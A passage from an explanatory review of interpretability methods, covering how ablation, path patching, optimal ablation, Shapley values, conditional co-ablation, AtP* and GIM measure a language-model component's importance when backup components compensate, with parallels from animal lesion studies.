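Mueller found an example of this problem in Pythia-70M. Earlier researchers had identified a feature in one of its attention layers that helps the model continue a numbered list. They had looked for components that affected the model's final prediction, and the circuit they found did not show what produced this feature. Mueller looked instead for components that affected the feature itself, and found earlier features that responded to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, then to increasing sequences. These features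 help explain how the model recognises a list, even if removing one of them hardly changes the prediction.

Mueller argues that ablations could miss components systematically, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Missing even a few components could therefore matter, though avoiding this would mean testing an enormous number of combinations. Measuring effects on a continuous scale does not solve the problem, since researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit.

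### In defence of total effects

Total effects are the right measure for some purposes, such as deciding whether to delete a head to make a model cheaper to run. The later components will respond to the deletion in the deployed model just as they did in the test. But the test predicts the effect of that deletion only, because removing a head and its backup together can do far more damage than their separate effects suggest.

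Repair is usually partial, so ablating a strong component can still have a larger effect than ablating a weak one. McGrath and colleagues conclude that automated searches based on ablation still provide some information about which components matter. If models repaired every component by the same percentage, ablation would rank components correctly by their contribution. With 70% repair, components that contribute 2.0 and 1.0 would have ablation effects of 0.6 and 0.3.

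Ablation can rank two components in the wrong order if the network repairs a different percentage of each one's loss. For example, if the stronger component contributes 2 units and the weaker one 1, repairing 90% of the first loss and 20% of the second would leave measured effects of 0.2 and 0.8. Rushing and Nanda found that repair varies between attention heads. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ablation would be most misleading about the components researchers most want to find.

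Direct effects are also an unreliable measure of a part's importance. In half erasure, a later component cancels half of what an earlier one writes, but the earlier component's direct effect still includes the full amount. McGrath and colleagues warn against interpreting a layer's output by its direct effect alone when a later layer will partly cancel that effect. Direct effects also leave out most of what early layers do.

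Halpern's definition has trouble with the same kind of case. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we keep the poison in the coffee but remove the antidote, the person dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. This verdict is unwanted because there would have been no poison without the antidote, and Halpern has to consider what is normal in order to avoid it. In full erasure, the early component likewise prevents a loss that would not exist without that component.

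### Several questions about importance

These measures disagree partly because "importance" can mean several things. Suppose a part adds 1.0 to a logit and also gives a later component the information it needs to add 2.0. A backup adds 0.5 while the part is working and 2.0 once the part is removed. The intact logit is 3.5, and removing both the part and the backup reduces it to 0.

| Question | Quantity that answers it | Change in the logit |
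|---|---|---|
| How much does the part itself add to the output? | Direct effect, with everything else held | −1.0 |
| What happens if someone removes only this part? | Total effect, with everything else free to respond | −1.5 |
| How much does the intact network's output depend on the part, directly and through its reader? | Effect of removal with only the backup held | −3.0 |
| How much depends on having either the part or its backup? | Total effect of removing both | −3.5 |
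| What is the part's share of that joint effect? | Average of its effects when removed before and after the backup | −2.25 |

The total effect after the animal has recovered, or after the model has had further training, shows whether the network can eventually do without the part. In this example, that effect could be anywhere from −1.5 to 0.

To find out whether the network uses information from the part or only needs it to be active, an experimenter can compare the effect of silencing the part with the effect of replacing its activity with its usual average. If only silencing damages the output, the part is probably permissive for that output, meaning it only needs to be active.

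## Ways to measure a part's contribution when others compensate

An experimenter who ablates part of a language model can either stop the other parts from responding or let them respond and measure what they do. Neuroscientists can't stop the rest of a living brain from responding, so they mostly vary which areas they silence and for how long.

### Holding other parts fixed

A direct effect leaves out whatever the ablated component does through later components. Path patching is more selective because the experimenter changes only what one component sends to another.

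In the earlier two-part example, a primary component writes 2.0 to a logit, a backup writes 0.3 and the rest of the model writes 0.5. Suppose the backup responds to the primary's output. Removing that output only from the direct path to the logit lowers the logit from 2.8 to 0.8. Removing it only from what the backup reads raises the backup's contribution to 1.7 and the logit to 4.2. The two changes, −2.0 and +1.4, add up to the total effect of −0.6, which is all that an ordinary ablation measures.

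Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path from input to output its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running sum, this gives

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four x's are the same text. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, the experimenter replaces x₃ with another text and sees whether y changes. To test a larger hypothesis, the experimenter keeps the original text on the paths that supposedly matter, uses a different text on the rest, and measures how much the output changes on average.

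Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads on a small two-layer model. The few paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the two heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%. The heads used several recent tokens instead of one, and one head also copied words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them.

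The number of paths doubles with every layer, so a network with 24 such layers has more than 16 million. Researchers therefore test sets of paths they already suspect are important. The method also shows only whether the chosen paths are sufficient to explain the output. If five identical components decide an output by majority vote, a hypothesis that names any three of them explains the output perfectly. A hypothesis can therefore score well while omitting redundant copies and dormant backups. Paths that cancel each other also count as unimportant, so a component and a later one that erases its output could both be left out of the explanation.

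Freezing the final normalisation isolates the effect of rescaling. Rushing and Nanda froze all later components after an ablation, once letting the normalisation's divisor σ change and once freezing it too. The difference between the two resulting logits comes from rescaling alone. This takes one extra pass and a stored copy of σ. But the frozen σ was computed before the ablation, so it doesn't match the residual stream it now divides. If the experimenter also freezes normalisation inside the model and an ablation halves the stream's length, later layers receive inputs half the usual size and may behave oddly.

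Researchers at Anthropic used a related technique, constrained patching, in their 2025 work on attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another on a single prompt. They change a feature over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at their original values, apart from the change itself. Other features can respond only after the range ends. A longer range blocks more compensation but shows less about how the model would respond on its own. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, which rules out softmax redistribution but leaves unexplained why a head attended to one word and not another.

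### Choosing the replacement value

Other parts respond to whatever vector the experimenter puts in place of the missing one, so the choice of vector affects how much they compensate. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes using the constant that does the least damage. Let M(x) be the model's normal output on text x, M(x, a) its output when the component's value is a, and L a measure of the difference between two outputs. The replacement is

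a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over texts

The paper argues that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the component conveyed about the text, and it may also insert false information, such as a name from another sentence, which the paper calls spoofing. Any constant deletes everything the component conveyed about the particular text, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from what it inserts.

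No replacement chosen independently of the text gives a lower average loss than a\*, the best constant. Resample ablation averages the loss over many replacement values. If three of those values give losses of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, while a\* gives a loss of 1 or less.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. The paper also compared these methods with a hand-built replacement for this task, which uses the component's output on the same sentence with different names. This inserts little that conflicts with the rest of the sentence, but the experimenter must construct a matching sentence for every text. Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to the hand-built replacement, with a correlation of 0.907,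 compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The experimenter has to find a\* by gradient descent, separately for each component and task. A more serious drawback here is that optal ablation still measures a total effect, because a\* is the constant at which the whole model, including any backups, does best. If one value leaves a backup dormant and another activates it, the search will select the one that activates it. The paper's definition counts the extra damage from the first value as spoofing, although part of it comes from the lack of compensation. A small loss under optimal ablation can therefore mean that the component conveys little, or that other parts replace it well. Holding the later components fixed at their original values while a\* is in place would help distinguish these cases.

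### Removing parts together

If one part can stand in for another, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The two-part example has four possible results.

| Parts removed | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0 |
| Primary | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Backup | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 2.3 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.4, which is the interaction between the two parts. We can also read it as the change in the backup's importance when the primary is removed. Removing the backup increases the loss by 0.3 while the primary is working and by 2.3 − 0.6 = 1.7 once the primary is gone.

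Here the interaction equals the self-repair, though redundant parts, such as the inputs of an OR gate, also interact. Testing every combination is impossible in a real model. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations in all.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint loss among the parts. A part's Shapley value is the loss that removing it adds, averaged over every order in which the parts could be removed. The primary adds 0.6 if it is removed first and 2.0 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is 1.3. The backup adds 0.3 if it is removed first and 1.7 if it is removed second, so its value is 1.0. The two values add up to the joint loss of 2.3.

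Alon Keinan and colleagues introduced this approach to neuroscience in 2004 as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Fakhar and Hilgetag used an average of this kind on their Space Invaders network. When there are many parts, the experimenter samples only some of the possible orders. A thousand orders of 100 parts still take about 100,000 runs, which is feasible in a small network. In animals, every new combination may need another session or animal, and the result depends on how long each animal had to recover.

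A Shapley value combines a part's contributions in several situations into one number. The backup's value of 1.0 therefore differs from its contribution both in the intact network and after the primary fails. When both inputs to an OR gate are active, each has a Shapley value of half the output, although neither compensates for the other.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an approximation called subsampling, which takes less compute. It removes random sets of components and compares the average damage when a given component is in the set with the average damage when it isn't. If each component has a probability p of being in the set, the estimate for the backup in our example is 0.3 + 1.4p, which is 0.44 when p is 0.1 and 1.0 when p is 0.5. The backup therefore appears more important when the experimenter chooses a larger p. Subsampling works best for averages over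 many texts, because each run can use a new text.

### Conditional co-ablation

Researchers who already know the primary components can skip most of these combinations. In conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of ablating a candidate u grows after they remove the primary set S:

score of u = (size of u's effect without S) − (size of u's effect with S in place)

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The method takes two runs per candidate, plus two reference runs that all candidates share. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, so testing them all takes 284 runs over the chosen texts.

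Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in an intact model can miss a dormant backup. A small example shows how. Let the output depend on a primary P, a backup B and an irrelevant part N:

y = P + (1 − P) × B + 0 × N

Suppose all three have the value 1. Then y is 1, and B has no influence because 1 − P is zero. B and N have the same activation and the same gradient, and ablating either one changes nothing, so any score based only on these measurements must be the same for B and N. But if P is 0, ablating B lowers y from 1 to 0, while ablating N still has no effect on y. The proof doesn't cover measurements that change two parts at once, and these could reveal the connection between P and B.

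On the name task, conditional co-ablation identified the eight known backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Measurements on the intact model alone scored at most 0.665. Measuring heads only after removing the name movers scored at most 0.767, because it doesn't distinguish heads that became important after the removal from heads that were already important.

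Comparing the two states seems to matter more than the exact measure of importance. A gradient-based estimate that used the same comparison reached 0.938. Tracking the change in each head's direct contribution scored higher, at 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names to compare. Conditional co-ablation doesn't need that information, so it is more useful for behaviours without an obvious right and wrong answer.

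These scores overstate how well the ranking separates backups from other heads, because only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.557, so other heads are mixed in with the known backups near the top. Some of them may be unidentified backups. Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs after removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups.

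Gong and colleagues also set S to each of the 16 matched sets of heads mentioned earlier, which they had picked from 5,000 random sets. The average score was only 0.40, so the method does more than detect heads that matter in any damaged model.

The method is less convincing outside this circuit. In 12 further tests involving four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's score with the damage caused by freezing it. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

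The user must also supply the primary set, and earlier ablations may have missed some of its members because of self-repair. Direct effects can help to find them, as they did for the name movers. The score also counts only growth in a component's effect. If a suppression head's effect weakens from −1.0 to −0.4 after an ablation, the head has offset 0.6 of the loss but may get a negative score. Conditional co-ablation can therefore find backups, but it can miss compensation by components that oppose a signal less after the ablation.

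### Correcting gradients

Even one run per component can be too many. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position separately. *Attribution patching* estimates all their total effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × gradient

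The gradient-based estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which fails when attention is nearly saturated. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them.

Compensation causes a different error. Suppose a component's direct effect is −2.0 and later components offset 1.8 of it, so the total effect is −0.2. If the gradient overstates the offset by a tenth, the estimated offset is 1.98 and the estimated total effect is −0.02, which makes the component look ten times less important.

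Kramár and colleagues' remedy is GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combine the results without their signs:

score = (sum of the sizes of the L estimates) / (L − 1)

Suppose the model in the example has three layers, with the component in the first and all the compensation in the second. Blocking the first layer gives an estimate of 0, since it blocks the component itself. Blocking the second gives −2.0, and blocking the third gives −0.02. The score is 2.02 / 2 = 1.01, so the component is no longer easy to miss. The benefit shrinks as the number of layers grows, because only one estimate leaves out the compensation. With 36 layers, the same component would score about 0.08.

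AtP\* combines GradDrop with the attention correction. GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if some results are reused. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, the plain method missed three important neurons on a prompt about which country a city is in, and GradDrop greatly improved their ranks. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect.

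Cancellation depends on the prompt, so GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend the attention correction alone for attention heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

GradDrop corrects errors in estimating a total effect, but even an accurate total effect understates a component's role when other parts compensate. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that GradDrop may help a little because one of its estimates leaves out the later response. But it can't reveal a fully dormant backup. AtP\* with GradDrop was the intact-model method that scored 0.665 in Gong and colleagues' comparison.

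Edin and colleagues instead designed their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), to estimate what would happen if several interacting components changed together. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It flattens the attention weights before calculating their gradients, because redistribution between similar tokens otherwise hides the importance of their scores.
- It treats the normalisation divisors as constants.
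- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

The earlier attention example had weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the gradient for the first token's score was about 0.01. GIM takes the square root of each weight and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The gradient becomes 0.45 × 0.09, or about 0.04, ignoring a constant factor that applies to every score. This makes the score harder to overlook, though the gradient is still far below the 0.98 lost when both similar tokens disappear.

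The halving corrects double counting. If an input of 3 becomes 12 along one route and 15 along another, multiplying the two results gives 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full drop once for each route.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on models including Llama 3.1 8B, using a public benchmark that measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve a model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method that had results on every task and 0.27 for random choices. It came first on ten of the eleven model-task pairs. On the benchmark's other metric, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM did about as well as the best existing gradient method.

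The correction for attention self-repair may not be the main reason for this success. In a related test of which input words mattered, Edin and colleagues left out one change at a time. For Llama-3.2 1B on one dataset, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the fixed divisors and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the flattened attention. Most of the other cases showed a similar pattern.

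GIM assumes that interacting attention scores always change together. If a component affects only one of two similar tokens, the other will still compensate, and GIM will overestimate the effect of ablating that component. Edin and colleagues therefore call their correction naive.

### Varying the strength of an intervention

Weakening a component by degrees, as Ahmad and colleagues did, shows how the response changes as the component gets weaker. Every test case needs a matching text with the opposite answer, because the difference between the two defines a dose. The method also takes many runs. Ahmad and colleagues had 648 combinations of eight doses and 81 later units to test on the statements. They also had to know which neurons were the core ones before they started.

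If two parts carry the same signal, weakening only one may give a misleading curve. In the models with two core neurons, weakening both by a small amount shifted the later units more than the sum of the shifts from weakening each alone. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the difference to the signal that the other neuron still carries when only one is weakened. The doses must also range widely enough to reach the edge of any activation plateau.

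### Varying the duration in animals

Neuroscientists can remove parts together, as in the experiments on both hemispheres of the mouse and on the two eye-movement areas of the monkey. They can also compare brief and long-lasting silencing in the same animal. The three-stage experiment by Quintana and colleagues took about 18 daily sessions per mouse, far more than a single lesion test, but it gives information about timing that a lesion can't.

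Halfway through a session, the researchers switched from silencing V1 on some trials to silencing it continuously. The mice did no better in the rest of that session than they had on the silenced trials, but they recovered the next day. When the researchers switched back, the deficit returned within half a session. The mice apparently took longer to start relying on other areas than to go back to relying on V1.

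Controls are particularly important with such a strong intervention. Destroying a part of the cortex that processes touch impaired performance on the visual task much less than destroying V1 did, so surgery alone doesn't explain the deficit. The light had no effect in mice without the light-sensitive protein.

Recording from downstream areas can show whether silencing an area has disturbed them, as the HVC recordings did for the songbird area Nif. In the mice, recording from the areas that receive V1's signals would test for homeostatic recovery more directly than comparing performance between sessions, as Quintana and colleagues did.

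An experimenter can record only from areas that seem likely to matter, and mammals may have many such areas. Behaviour can also recover before neural activity fully does, as it did in Torok and colleagues' zebra finches.

### Choosing a method

The choice of measure depends first on whether we want to know what happens when a part is removed or what the part does in the intact network.

1. **To predict the result of a removal,** reproduce the planned removal as closely as possible and let everything else respond. If the model will receive further training, or the animal will have weeks to recover, measure again afterwards. The total effect answers this question, so none of the corrections above are needed.

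2. **To find what a part does in an intact model,** measure its direct and total effects with the same replacement value. Use resample or optimal ablation, and check whether mean ablation gives a similar answer. If the part acts mainly through later components, use path patching to follow its influence.

3. **To explain why the total effect is smaller than the direct effect,** freeze the normalisation first, then freeze groups of later components. Those that close the gap when held fixed are responsible for the compensation.

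4. **To find unknown backups of a known part,** use conditional co-ablation. Repeat it with other parts whose removal does similar damage, and freeze the best candidates to confirm that they offset the loss. Joint damage alone isn't enough. It also needs a control for the size of the disturbance, like the shuffled one that Kousar and Zia used.

5. **To search a model too large for individual ablations,** screen its components with AtP\* or GIM, then ablate the highest-ranked ones to remove false alarms. Remove some random sets of the low-ranked components as well, since the screening may have missed important ones.

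6. **To distinguish a backup from a component that stops opposing a signal,** read its contribution in the intact model and then at several doses. A component that starts below zero and rises towards it has stopped opposing the signal. One that starts near zero or above and rises has taken on more of the work.

7. **To divide credit among parts that can replace one another,** calculate Shapley values, and report the single and joint effects beside them. Otherwise a reader can't tell a busy component from an idle one with a large role in reserve.

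8. **To find what an area does in an animal,** compare brief with sustained silencing, return to brief silencing after any recovery, and record from downstream areas throughout. If behaviour recovers, silence the areas that might have taken over.
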